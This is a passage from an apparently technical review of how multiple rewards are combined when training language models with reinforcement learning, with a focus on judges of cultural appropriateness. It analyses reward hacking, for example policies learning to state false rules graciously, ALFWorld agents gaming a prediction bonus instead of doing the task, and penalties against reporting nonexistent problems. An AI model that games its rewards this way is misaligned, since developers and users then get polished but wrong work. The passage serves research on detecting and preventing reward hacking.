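A now earns at least 1 whatever the judge thinks of its manners, and B still earns nothing.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a gate on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model earned one reward for solving mathematics problems and another for keeping its answer within 4,000 tokens. Brevity was much easier to learn. Under GRPO, training cut overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 85.6% to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by less than half a percentage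 point, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25. With the gate, which gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy recovered to 53.3% and overlong answers rose to 29.2%. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects. Length can be measured without judgement, unlike cultural appropriateness, but an assistant may likewise find it easier to sound gracious than to get the firm's rules right.

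The gated score can also come from a judge. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images and had a judge rate each caption's clarity, fluency and coherence. These points count only if the caption's length falls within set bounds relative to a reference caption. Because the condition is length rather than accuracy, a false caption can still earn these points.

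A correctness gate has prevented accuracy from collapsing, but with little gain over rewarding correctness alone. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to grade mathematical reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. With this grade as the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, first rose to 44.0%. Answers then grew steadily longer, and accuracy ended at 2.4% while the reward reached its maximum. Multiplying the grade by the correctness of the final answer prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% from rewarding correctness alone.

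### Flattening the high scores

An older approach keeps the addition but first transforms each score so that further gains on a criterion that is already good enough bring little. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, developed it for Bradley–Terry reward models, whose raw scores have no upper limit. They call an answer good on a criterion if it would be preferred to a reference answer, and replace the raw score rₖ with the logarithm of the probability of that:

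u = Σₖ log σ(rₖ − rₖ^ref)

Below the reference, u rises almost as fast as the raw score, and above it u levels off. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements on the criteria are independent, the sum measures how likely the answer is to be good on every criterion.

The paper works through a case of compensation. One answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both criteria. Another does so with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the gap between 0.9 and 0.99 is as large on the Bradley–Terry scale as the gap between 0.45 and 0.9. After the transformation, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8 (0.81 divided by 0.4455). The flattening also removes much of the incentive to exploit the reward model where it is least reliable. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance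 of beating the reference multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 10 under raw scores, but by only 1.01 after the transformation. (These factors assume a KL coefficient of 1.)

In experiments with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, an outside judge found the transformed sum better at every strength of the KL penalty. Models trained on the plain sum usually lost one of the two qualities, and results worsened as the policy moved far from its starting point. The choice of reference matters. For helpfulness it was the 85th percentile of the starting model's own answers, and for harmlessness it was a stock refusal. CRISP-RM's sigmoid, by contrast, flattens both ends of the scale, so it also weakens the incentive to improve very bad answers.

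The table applies each rule to the four answers. In the last row, accuracy is a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 rather than 1 or 0, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

| Rule | A (right, blunt) | B (wrong, gracious) | C (right, tactful) | D (wrong, curt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, w = 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.05 |
| Sum, w = 2 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
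| Gate, w = 0.5 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms | −1.62 | −4.71 | −0.37 | −6.91 |

Summing logarithms makes it harder, but not impossible, for a high score on one criterion to offset a low score on another. If the developer multiplies the appropriateness term by more than about 3.1, B scores higher than A under this formula too.

### What GRPO does to the weight

GRPO reinforces answers according to how far their rewards are above or below the group's average, so the order of the rewards doesn't fully determine what training encourages. With a weighted sum, B earns more than the average of the four answers once w exceeds about 1.18, well before it overtakes A. At w = 2, training discourages the right answer, A, which has an advantage of −0.06, and encourages the wrong answer, B, which has an advantage of +0.43.

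On a hard prompt, where right answers are rare, even a cautiously chosen weight doesn't prevent this. In a group of eight with one A, one B and six copies of D, the average reward is 0.23 when w is 0.5. B's reward of 0.45 is above that average, so B gets an advantage of +0.62. A's advantage is much larger (+2.46), but training makes B more likely as well. A gate would give B an advantage of −0.38, the same as D.

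If all the answers in a group are equally accurate, the weight disappears altogether. Every answer then has the same a, and

rᵢ = a + w · sᵢ

The mean of the group is a + w · mean(s), and its standard deviation is w · std(s), for any positive w. Hence

Aᵢ = w · (sᵢ − mean(s)) / (w · std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)

Accuracy drops out in the subtraction and w in the division. The table shows the advantages for a tiny weight and a large one.

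| Group | Advantages at w = 0.01 | Advantages at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B, B, D, D (all wrong) | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| A, A, C, C (all right) | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| A, B, C, D (mixed) | +0.99, −0.99, +1.00, −1.01 | −0.06, +0.43, +1.18, −1.55 |

In the all-right group this does little harm, as the developer presumably wants the more tactful of two correct answers. In the all-wrong group it teaches the policy to state a false rule graciously, and lowering w from 2 to 0.01 doesn't change that. Only a weight of zero removes the effect entirely, though an extremely small one would weaken it because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. Combining the scores with a product or a gate gives every answer in the all-wrong group a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from it.

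Such groups are common. In the mathematics runs of Tan and colleagues, the share of training samples from groups that were entirely right or entirely wrong rose from about 40% to 69%. If they had added a soft score to correctness, the soft score alone would have determined the training signal on all of those samples. They don't say how many of the groups were entirely wrong, but harder prompts would probably produce more of them.

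Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proved the cancellation for groups in which every attempt fails and then tested it. Small language models acted as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Success earned 10 points and failure none, and a small extra reward depended on how well the agent predicted what it would see next. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for this extra reward. Final success rates were 1% or less in all three runs, and the inflated advantages were about equally large. The agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success rates matched those of training without the extra reward.

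These experiments support the mechanism, but they don't show what would happen with a cultural judge, because the extra reward came from a rule-based check unrelated to manners. Amplification alone was not enough for a collapse. Wang concluded from a control with random noise of the same variance that the policy must also be able to game the signal.

The same amplification can also strengthen a useful signal. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small model on 30 competition problems without an answer key, rewarding each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. They added a bonus of at most 0.05 for patterns in the model's token probabilities associated with good reasoning, which was too small to lift a minority answer above a majority one. When all the answers in a group agree, the bonus's small weight approximately cancels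 out, so the bonus is amplified. Average accuracy on four tests was about 2 points higher than after training without the bonus. However, the answers in a unanimous group can all be wrong.

When GRPO normalises rewards, it amplifies noise as much as signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of the right update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards within the group, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound if everything else stays the same. When a judge's scores barely differ, much of what GRPO reinforces may therefore be due to chance.

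One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage in a uniform group is then w · (sᵢ − mean(s)), so a small weight has a small effect again. This worked in ALFWorld but not in a tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, where models had to call software functions correctly and in a set format. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the model trained without the division learned the calls about as well, but none of its answers had the correct format, down from 76%.

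### Normalizing each score separately

Liu and colleagues' own proposal, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), divides each score by its own standard deviation before adding:

Aᵢ = (aᵢ − mean(a)) / std(a) + w · (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)

A second step rescales these sums across the whole training batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Ichihara and colleagues had already used the first step in 2025 to fix their translation model, which then wrote Japanese again. The outside judge preferred its translations 68.8% of the time when comparing them with the untrained model's.

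GDPO was developed because GRPO discards information. Suppose two answers each score 0 or 1 on two criteria. If one answer fails both, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for meeting both. Ye and colleagues point out that, with continuous scores, GRPO gives the same advantage to any two answers with the same total, such as one that scores 1 and 0.2 and another that scores 0.3 and 0.9. GDPO generally gives them different advantages.

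In the tool-calling experiment, a small model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under GRPO. On AIME, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers. The best result came from combining GDPO with a gate that restricted the length reward to correct answers. With this combination, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% on AIME, up from 55.4% before training, and only 12.3% of its answers were too long. Ye and colleagues also found that GDPO worked better than GRPO for their captions, where one of the scores was a judge's opinion of the writing.

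Under GDPO, the weight w regains some of its effect. In the all-wrong group B, B, D, D, accuracy contributes nothing and appropriateness contributes +w or −w. The batch step then scales every group by the same factor, so halving w roughly halves the push towards wrong but appropriate answers, as long as other groups dominate the batch.

But under GDPO, equal weights no longer keep the right answer first. In the group A, B, C, D, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 and appropriateness one of 0.33, so dividing each score by its standard deviation enlarges appropriateness more. With w = 1, GDPO gives A +0.18 and B +0.27 before the batch step, whereas a plain sum ranks A first, by 1.2 to 0.9. The value of w at which B overtakes A drops from about 1.43 with the plain sum to 0.96 with GDPO.

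The effect is greatest when the soft score hardly varies. For example, two right answers might each get 0.50 for appropriateness and two wrong ones 0.52, a difference that could easily be noise. A plain sum with w = 1 gives the right answers advantages of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GDPO turns the 0.02 difference into −1 for the right answers and +1 for the wrong ones, which cancels the contribution from accuracy and leaves all four advantages at zero.

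In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report that GDPO failed severely when one reward was nearly constant. Their models had to solve mathematics problems within a length limit that they already met 90 to 94% of the time before training. GDPO brought compliance close to 100%, but average accuracy fell from 25.8% to 13.4% for the smaller model and from 33.3% to 14.7% for the larger. A plain sum raised accuracy to 39.0% and 46.3%. Separate normalization inflates rare length violations, but it doesn't explain the collapse on its own, because accuracy was still 38.8% and 45.4% with separate normalization and no batch step. In the paper's tool-calling tests, GDPO did slightly better than the sum.

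*What Broke & Why* also reports four failed attempts at GDPO-style training, none of which beat a single reward that gave extra points only for correct answers. It attributes this to the additional scores diluting the correctness signal. The evidence is weaker than four failures would suggest, because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

Jiang and colleagues instead weight each score in proportion to its standard deviation in the group, so a nearly constant score has little influence. Their models reached 42.2% and 47.5% with almost perfect compliance. But if every answer in a group is wrong, accuracy has a standard deviation of zero, and the soft score again receives the entire weight, whatever w was.

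Tan and colleagues' method, PAPO, instead normalizes correctness over the whole group and the judge's grade over the correct answers alone, then adds the two. Wrong answers can't gain from a good grade, and a group with no right answers gives no training signal. Accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 51.3%, five points above training on correctness alone, and PAPO did better in 28 of 30 comparisons across models and tests. But PAPO doesn't guarantee that right answers rank above wrong ones. For example, a group of 16 might have eight right answers, seven with a grade of 1 and one with 0.5. The answer graded 0.5 gets an advantage of about −1.65 while each wrong answer gets −1, so training would discourage a correct answer with minor flaws more than an incorrect one.

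### Changing the denominator, or training separate policies

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the weighted sum as it is and change only what GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a score with a large spread dominates it. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, ρ, which doesn't depend on scale:

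Aᵢ = Σₖ (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / (√(Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ) + ε)

Here rₖᵢ is answer i's weighted score on criterion k, and ε is a tiny constant. A score that is the same for every answer drops out of the denominator. In the all-wrong group, only appropriateness remains. Its correlation with itself is 1, so the advantage is nearly w · (sᵢ − mean(s)), which again depends on both the weight and the size of the score difference. With w = 0.5, B gets +0.2 and D gets −0.2, instead of +1 and −1.

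If two scores move in exactly opposite directions within a group, their correlations add up to zero, and only ε keeps the advantages finite. This happens in the group above with scores of 0.50 and 0.52.

Hu and colleagues used seven rewards to train models to write code, including rewards for passing all tests, running without errors and running fast. With CorrGRPO, the largest model solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% with GRPO and 48.9% with GDPO. CorrGRPO also scored highest at the three smaller model sizes, though its lead over GRPO was as small as 0.8 percentage points. Programs can check all seven rewards, so these results don't show how well CorrGRPO works when a judge's scores are noisy.

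PRISM, a method from Liang and colleagues, trains one "positive" policy per reward instead of merging the rewards into a single training score. It also trains a shared "negative" policy, which learns to produce answers that fail on any of the rewards. All the policies are the same language model with different learned prefixes. For each new token, PRISM adds up the positive policies' scores for every candidate, multiplied by chosen weights, and subtracts the negative policy's score. A developer could therefore lower the weight on politeness without retraining. Generating an answer takes more computation because every policy has to process each token.

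On science questions, PRISM scored 62.7 overall with the weakest of three models, compared with 45.0 for GDPO, the best alternative. Most of the gain was in formatting. On GPQA, correct formatting rose to 81% from at most 28% with the other methods, while accuracy rose only from 30.8% to 33.0%. With the strongest model, PRISM led by 0.6 points overall. The published lead for the remaining model is 8.0 points, but that figure appears to come from an inconsistently calculated average. The calculation used for the other rows gives a lead of about 2.6 points.

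Training separate policies doesn't make a soft score more accurate. On a prompt where every answer is wrong, no accuracy reward constrains the policy trained for appropriateness. The negative policy offers some protection because it learns to imitate inaccurate answers, which PRISM then steers away from. The amount of protection depends on the weights the developer chooses at generation time.

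## What do cultural reward models respond to, and what do policies trained on them learn?

Training increases whatever the appropriateness score actually measures, however the developer combines the scores. A reward model can pick the right answer to most test questions by relying on a feature that merely accompanies good answers, such as the name of the country. Researchers can check for this by making controlled edits to an answer and measuring how much its score changes.

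### Editing the content and editing the surface

Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish from the everyday-knowledge part of CARB and made four edits to the correct answers. One question was which beliefs about China are true, and the original answer was that the Chinese value collectivism, family ties and harmony.

| Edit | Effect on the example | What the score should do |
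|---|---|---|
| Change the cultural content | The Chinese now value individualism and personal space | Fall clearly |
| Remove the culture's name | "The Chinese" becomes "people" | Stay about the same |
| Switch language | The Chinese text becomes Spanish | Stay about the same |
| Rephrase | Same claims in other words | Stay about the same |

Only the first edit changes what the answer claims about the culture. The team tested the edits on ten reward models, five that output a number and five that write a verdict. Because the second kind gives no score to compare, the team used the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer given the question. This substitute's correlation with the models' ordinary verdicts ranged from 0.53 to 0.71, depending on the type of question.

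Three of the ten models reacted most to the edit that made the answer wrong: Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which outputs a number, and the two largest models that write verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The other seven reacted more to surface edits. A policy trained against one of those seven might gain more from naming the country than from getting its customs right.

However, some of the surface edits can make an answer worse. Zhang and colleagues concede that removing the name can make it unclear which culture the answer is about. They also expect a lower score when the answer is in a different language from the question, because reward models learn from pairs in which the two match. They think a robust model should cope with the mismatch, since some users want a reply in another language. But a Spanish reply to a Chinese question deserves a lower score if the user didn't ask for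 Spanish. The log-probability measure is also a problem here, because Spanish text is an unlikely continuation of a Chinese question whatever its content. Rephrasing is the cleanest control, and it had the least effect on scores. The test is therefore stronger evidence that these seven models underweight content than that they overweight form.

A second test looked at language alone. The team kept each question in its original language, translated the answer into the benchmark's other languages, and computed

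consistency = e^(−k·|Δ|)

where Δ is the difference between the score of the translated answer and that of the answer in the question's own language, and k sets how quickly consistency drops as the difference grows. Identical scores give 1. Consistency was low for most question languages, although better reward models did better. The Skywork model, which is built on the Chinese model Qwen3, was most consistent when the question was in Chinese. Two models built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the mix of languages in the original training data is responsible, but they didn't test this.

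Under GRPO, such a bias starts to affect the policy when a few answers in a group switch language, because training then reinforces or discourages switching. The translation model that stopped writing Japanese shows that policies do learn to switch.

### Polite advice that breaks the custom

The farewell gift example comes from a test in which Yuan and colleagues varied the advice but kept the style constant. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three answers for each of 100 NormCompass scenarios, with instructions to give all three the same tone, fluency and approximate length. The appropriate answer follows the norm. The generic answer is just as polite and detailed but leaves out the decisive action, and the opposite answer recommends the reverse and gives a plausible reason. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated the answers independently, and the team kept the 71 triplets whose ratings were in the intended order.

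CRISP-RM recovered that order more often than general-purpose reward models did. The general models could often tell the appropriate answer from the generic one but were much less reliable at telling it from the opposite one, as in the farewell case. A likely reason is that these models give high scores to answers that politely recommend a definite course of action, and that what the answers recommend has little effect on the score. Such a model would do well on a test that compares good advice with vague advice, so a developer needs wrong answers that are as well written as the right ones to expose the weakness.

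The comparison somewhat favours CRISP-RM because GPT-5.6 Sol provided its training ratings and also wrote and filtered the triplets. The test therefore partly measures how closely CRISP-RM follows GPT-5.6 Sol. The filter may also have removed customs for which either course of action is acceptable.

A reward model can also favour one group's taste over another's within the same country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested, in seven countries, a weighting method for balancing such preferences. The method improved reward models for minority preferences by up to 7 points over the baseline. Separate evaluations of each subcommunity showed that it also reduced excessive bias towards any one of them.

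### What training on these rewards did

Yuan and colleagues then trained three small policies with GRPO for 880 steps, sampling eight answers per question. They compared four rewards and kept the main settings the same. The first was CRISP-RM. The second was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose reward model of the same size. The third, modelled on an earlier method called CuSiR, combined judges' scores for cultural fit, social fit and politeness. The fourth added a reward for norm grounding (explained below) to CRISP-RM.

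Besides NormCompass, they used CultureForest and CulShield. CultureForest has 1,870 open-ended questions, and a verifier model classifies each answer as satisfying, violating or not addressing each of three norms. CulShield consists of yes-or-no questions about cultural knowledge. Answers in an invalid format count as zero or wrong, so the table also gives CultureForest scores for valid answers alone.

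| Policy and reward | NormCompass | CultureForest | CultureForest, valid only | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 3.27 | 56.18 | 56.72 | 73.07 |
| General reward | 3.52 | 23.96 | 24.29 | 76.66 |
| CuSiR-style | 3.08 | 24.52 | 25.30 | 69.53 |
| CRISP-RM | 3.69 | 57.60 | 58.13 | 80.19 |
| CRISP-RM + grounding | 3.86 | 60.28 | 61.46 | 77.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 3.71 | 60.07 | 60.69 | 69.59 |
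| General reward | 3.60 | 29.39 | 31.88 | 72.42 |
| CuSiR-style | 3.59 | 26.13 | 27.76 | 67.86 |
| CRISP-RM | 3.95 | 60.08 | 60.87 | 74.09 |
| CRISP-RM + grounding | 4.01 | 58.75 | 61.24 | 74.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before training | 2.29 | 39.93 | 46.99 | 55.83 |
| General reward | 2.77 | 31.92 | 33.07 | 61.77 |
| CuSiR-style | 2.16 | 20.99 | 23.30 | 53.43 |
| CRISP-RM | 3.02 | 51.79 | 56.14 | 60.47 |
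| CRISP-RM + grounding | 3.09 | 53.72 | 57.14 | 57.24 |

When trained with the general reward, Qwen3-4B improved on NormCompass and CulShield but lost more than half its score on CultureForest, a decline that a developer who ran only the first two tests would have missed.

Broken formatting doesn't explain the fall. Qwen3-4B's score dropped by 32.4 points among valid answers and 32.2 points among all answers. For Qwen3-8B, formatting accounts for about 2 of the 31 points lost. The DeepSeek model's formatting improved, since the two columns imply that about 15% of its answers were invalid before training and under 4% afterwards. Its overall score therefore fell by only 8 points, although its score on valid answers fell by 14. Formatting explains over a third of Qwen3-4B's gain on NormCompass, which shrinks from 0.24 to 0.15 when only valid answers count.

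The published curves show Qwen3-4B's CultureForest score falling steadily as it trained on the general reward, but they don't show the reward itself, so we can't tell from them whether this was reward hacking. The earlier test, in which reward models picked the best of several answers, provides some evidence. All seven general models' picks scored lower on CultureForest with 16 candidates than with 8, while CRISP-RM's picks improved. Stronger selection by a general reward model therefore produced worse answers, as on the falling side of the curves that Gao and colleagues charted.

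These selection effects are small, at most about 2.5 points below random picks when averaged over the six models that wrote the answers. For answers written by Qwen3-8B, the one that the Skywork model ranked highest of eight scored slightly above a random pick on average (60.5 against 59.6), but training on the same reward lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 31 points. The effect of such mild selection therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of training.

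The results also don't show what the damaged policies were writing. Their advice may have become less specific about customs. NormCompass grades the practical outcome of the advice, whereas CultureForest checks for three norms, so an answer that no longer addressed some of those norms could lose points on CultureForest but not on NormCompass.

CRISP-RM's results are strongest on NormCompass, where the judge that graded them also supplied the reward model's training labels. On CultureForest, a more independent test, training on CRISP-RM alone clearly improved only the weakest policy, the DeepSeek model, which gained 11.9 points, or 9.2 among valid answers. Qwen3-4B gained 1.4 points and Qwen3-8B gained nothing. The paper gives no error bars for these scores. The best-supported finding is that the culture-specific reward avoided the damage done by the general one.

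The CuSiR-style reward lowered every score for every policy, even though its cultural judge was given the correct norm. Giving a judge the written norm is evidently not enough to make its score safe to train on. All three judges were the same small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the weights on their scores changed during training. Yuan and colleagues built this version of the reward themselves and didn't test its parts separately, so the lower scores could have come from the politeness score, the weak judge or the changing weights.

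A larger comparison suggests that CARB scores help to predict such outcomes. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each of 17 reward models, using 15,000 prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. GPT-4o then rated the trained policies' answers on two open-ended cultural tests. Accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in those ratings, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general-purpose benchmark translated into many languages, accounted for less than 10%. One Skywork model scored 88.5% on M-RewardBench and 56.7% on CARB, and the policy trained on it earned 4.1 out of 10 on OMGEval, one of the two tests. A Llama-based reward model scored lower on M-RewardBench (79.8%) but higher on CARB (61.8%), and the policy trained on it earned 7.0.

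### Rewarding the policy for using the norm

A policy can give the right advice for the wrong reason. To discourage this, Yuan and colleagues trained a second model, the Norm Grounding Supervisor, which reads the written norm, the scenario, the policy's answer and the short explanation that accompanies it. It estimates the probability that the response rests on the norm, and the total reward becomes

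r = r_CRISP + λ · p(grounded)

where λ is the weight of the supervisor's estimate. The supervisor is a version of Qwen3-8B trained as a classifier on about 16,500 examples. On a separate test of 117 examples, it scored 88% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts both classes equally.

The team varied λ, the weight on the supervisor's estimate, with little effect on results. Values of 0.1 and 0.2 were close to the best in most settings, but the team does not state which value the main runs used. λ may matter little partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the CRISP scores of eight answers lie within 0.02 of each other and the supervisor's estimates range from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates add a spread of 0.08 at λ = 0.1 and 0.16 at λ = 0.2. They largely determine the ranking in both cases, so the normalized advantages are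 similar.

Adding the supervisor improved all three policies' NormCompass scores and their CultureForest scores for valid answers, although Qwen3-8B's overall CultureForest score fell. But it reduced the gains in cultural knowledge for two policies. Compared with training on CRISP-RM alone, CulShield scores were 2.3 points lower for Qwen3-4B and 3.2 lower for the DeepSeek model.

GPT-5.6 Sol also rated how well each explanation captured the relevant norm, giving 0 for missing it, 1 for capturing it partly and 2 for stating it clearly. Among valid answers, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 0.85 to 1.20 with CRISP-RM alone and to 1.27 with the supervisor. The other two policies showed the same pattern. Most of the improvement came from CRISP-RM, even though it is not shown the explanation. GRPO reinforces the explanation along with the rest of the response, so explanations that lead to good advice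 also become more likely. This is some of the better evidence that the policies learned about customs and not just about phrasing, since CRISP-RM could not reward an explanation for sounding culturally informed.

The benefits were uneven. Yuan and colleagues grouped the scenarios by how well the untrained policy's explanation had captured the norm, then compared the average quality of the advice on the 1-to-5 scale. The averages include only scenarios where all three versions of a policy gave valid answers.

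| Untrained policy's explanation | Before training | CRISP-RM | CRISP-RM + grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the norm | 2.29 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Captured it partly | 3.69 | 3.73 | 3.88 |
| Stated it clearly | 4.77 | 4.44 | 4.63 |

Training helped most where the untrained policy had missed the norm, and advice got worse where the policy had already recognized it. Some of this is probably regression to the mean. The team sampled one response per scenario, so a lucky response could put a scenario in the top group, and a second response from the same untrained policy would tend to score lower. The top group also started at 4.77 out of 5, which left little room to improve. A second sample from the untrained policy would show how much of the loss training caused. Comparing the last two columns avoids this problem because neither set of responses determined the groups. That comparison suggests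 that the supervisor prevented about half of the loss.

### A run described as cultural reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues present one training run as an initial exploration of "cultural reward hacking". They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on preference verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the seven models that had reacted more to surface edits than to content. For validation, they used BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge.

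The training reward peaked near step 100 and then fell steeply until the run ended at about step 250. The validation reward did the same at a lower level. Entropy, a measure of how randomly the policy chooses tokens, dipped at first and then climbed from about step 50. The researchers conclude that the policy first learned the task, then found a loophole that let simple or random answers earn reward, and finally lost what it had learned.

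The training reward fell, which is hard to reconcile with this account, because a policy that exploits a loophole in its reward should earn more of that reward.

Unstable training explains the curves at least as well as reward hacking does. If a weak judge's verdicts are close to random for many pairs of answers, the updates push the policy in no consistent direction, and its choices can become more random while its reward declines. An unsuitable learning rate could produce similar curves. Hacking is still possible, because the policy could have learned to exploit the judge before step 100, while the reward was still rising, and become unstable later. Human ratings of saved versions from before and after the peak would help separate the two explanations, as would repeating the run with a different random seed. The researchers report neither, and they show no examples of answers from late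 in training. The run is a reason for caution about training on a weak cultural judge, but it doesn't establish that the policy learned to exploit the judge.

### Training a judge to write its own criteria

The same team's remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains the judge instead of the policy. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes criteria that a person from the culture might use, gives each a weight, compares the answers and names a winner. It receives two rewards for this. The first is +1 if the verdict matches the labelled preference and −1 if it doesn't. The second measures whether the criteria and reasoning helped:

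R_appr = average over the tokens of j of [log p(j | question, answers, reasoning) − log p(j | question, answers)]

where j is the correct verdict and p is the judge's own probability. Suppose the judge would give the right verdict half the time without reasoning. If its reasoning raises this to 80%, the reward for a one-token verdict is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. Reasoning that lowers it to 20% earns −0.92.

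This reward is itself a composite, with one part for accuracy and one for a softer quality, how apt the criteria are. The second part is tied to the correct verdict, so criteria lose points if they make a wrong verdict more likely. However, it rewards criteria that help the judge, and a local person might not recognize them as apt. Text that just announces the right winner early could also score well.

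The trained judges improved on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of both benchmarks (percent correct):

| Judge | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 77.1 | 62.6 |
| Think-as-Locals, 7B | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1, 7B, as published | 77.8 | 54.6 |
| RM-R1, 7B, retrained on the team's data | 79.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 86.0 | 71.4 |
| Think-as-Locals, 32B | 89.5 | 84.3 |

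Much of the gain on CARB probably comes from the data. Zhang and colleagues retrained RM-R1, an existing method for training judges that reason, in a comparable set-up. Its score rose by 21 points, ending 3.3 points behind Think-as-Locals. Nearly half of the roughly 35,000 training examples were cultural preferences that the team had set aside while building CARB, so the training set resembles the test. The gains on CARB were smaller with other starting models, ranging from 6.5 points for Mistral to 8.7 for Gemma.

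In an ablation, which removes one component at a time, dropping the correctness reward reduced accuracy most, and using both rewards gave the highest accuracy. Dropping the reward for criteria made the judge's output more random and its length more erratic. When the team repeated the four edits from their first test after training, changes to content influenced the judge more than before and surface changes influenced it less. The effect of surface changes dropped sharply when the judge wrote out its criteria.

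In one published example, a trained judge answers a question about culture using criteria that aren't specific to culture. The question asks which observation about Chinese etiquette is accurate. One answer says guests usually arrive punctually at someone's home, and the other says arriving slightly late is normal because punctuality seems too eager. The untrained judge chose the second answer. The trained judge chose the first, which was the labelled answer, after weighting accuracy at 60%, relevance at 30% and completeness at 10%. It got the answer right because it applied the correct norm, which the criteria didn't contain. The experiments measure only benchmark accuracy, so they don't show whether a policy trained against this judge would find new ways to exploit it.

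### Rewarding accuracy and appropriateness together

No run has come to light that rewards factual accuracy together with cultural appropriateness and then tests for hacking. Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CulSTAR*, come closest. They trained assistants for conversations with users from ten regions of East and Southeast Asia, in which a custom that comes up early may matter again many turns later. The assistant keeps a written memory of the user's background and can look up customs and taboos. Its reward for answering is

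R = R_rule + R_judge − P

The rule-based part can contribute up to about 0.38. It compares the assistant's steps with annotations to check, for example, whether the assistant chose the right tool and recorded the user's background correctly. The judged part can contribute up to 0.57 and covers qualities such as cultural consistency, avoiding taboos and achieving the user's goal. P contains penalties, including one for unsupported claims. Accuracy here therefore mostly means following the right procedure, and the facts in the reply are not checked against an answer key. Two later stages, in which the assistant reviews its answer and revises it if necessary, have their own rewards and advantages.

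Zheng and colleagues anticipated some reward hacking and penalized unnecessary tool calls, saving the same information twice and reporting problems that don't exist. Each unnecessary call carries a penalty of 0.05, capped at 0.15 in total, so calls after the third add nothing to it. Another penalty applies if tool use or memory falls below a set minimum, which is meant to stop the policy from sacrificing these abilities for more fluent answers. The team did not train a version without these penalties, so their experiments don't show whether the policy would have learned these behaviors without them.

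The results are encouraging, and they come from a different judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored answers during training, while GPT-5.5 decided afterwards whether each answer respected the customs that applied. On whether an answer respected or violated a custom, GPT-5.5's agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how often a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters directly contradicted a custom that applied (percent of cases):

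| Version | English | Users' own languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2 | 10.3 |
| With memory, before reinforcement learning | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Full method | 7.2 | 7.5 |

An improvement is less likely to be an artefact of the first judge if a second judge confirms it. But both judges are language models and may share biases. The paper also doesn't plot the training reward against the outside score, which would make reward hacking visible.

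For comparison, the team trained a policy with the same tools and memory but rewarded only its final answers. In English, it respected customs slightly more often than the full method did, but it also contradicted them more often, in 11.1% of cases. This is possible because the measure of respect also counts omissions as failures, so a policy can omit fewer customs while contradicting more of them. In the users' own languages, the comparison policy contradicted customs more often than the untrained model did. Without its reward curve, one can't tell whether it was exploiting the reward or had learned too little about the earlier turns.

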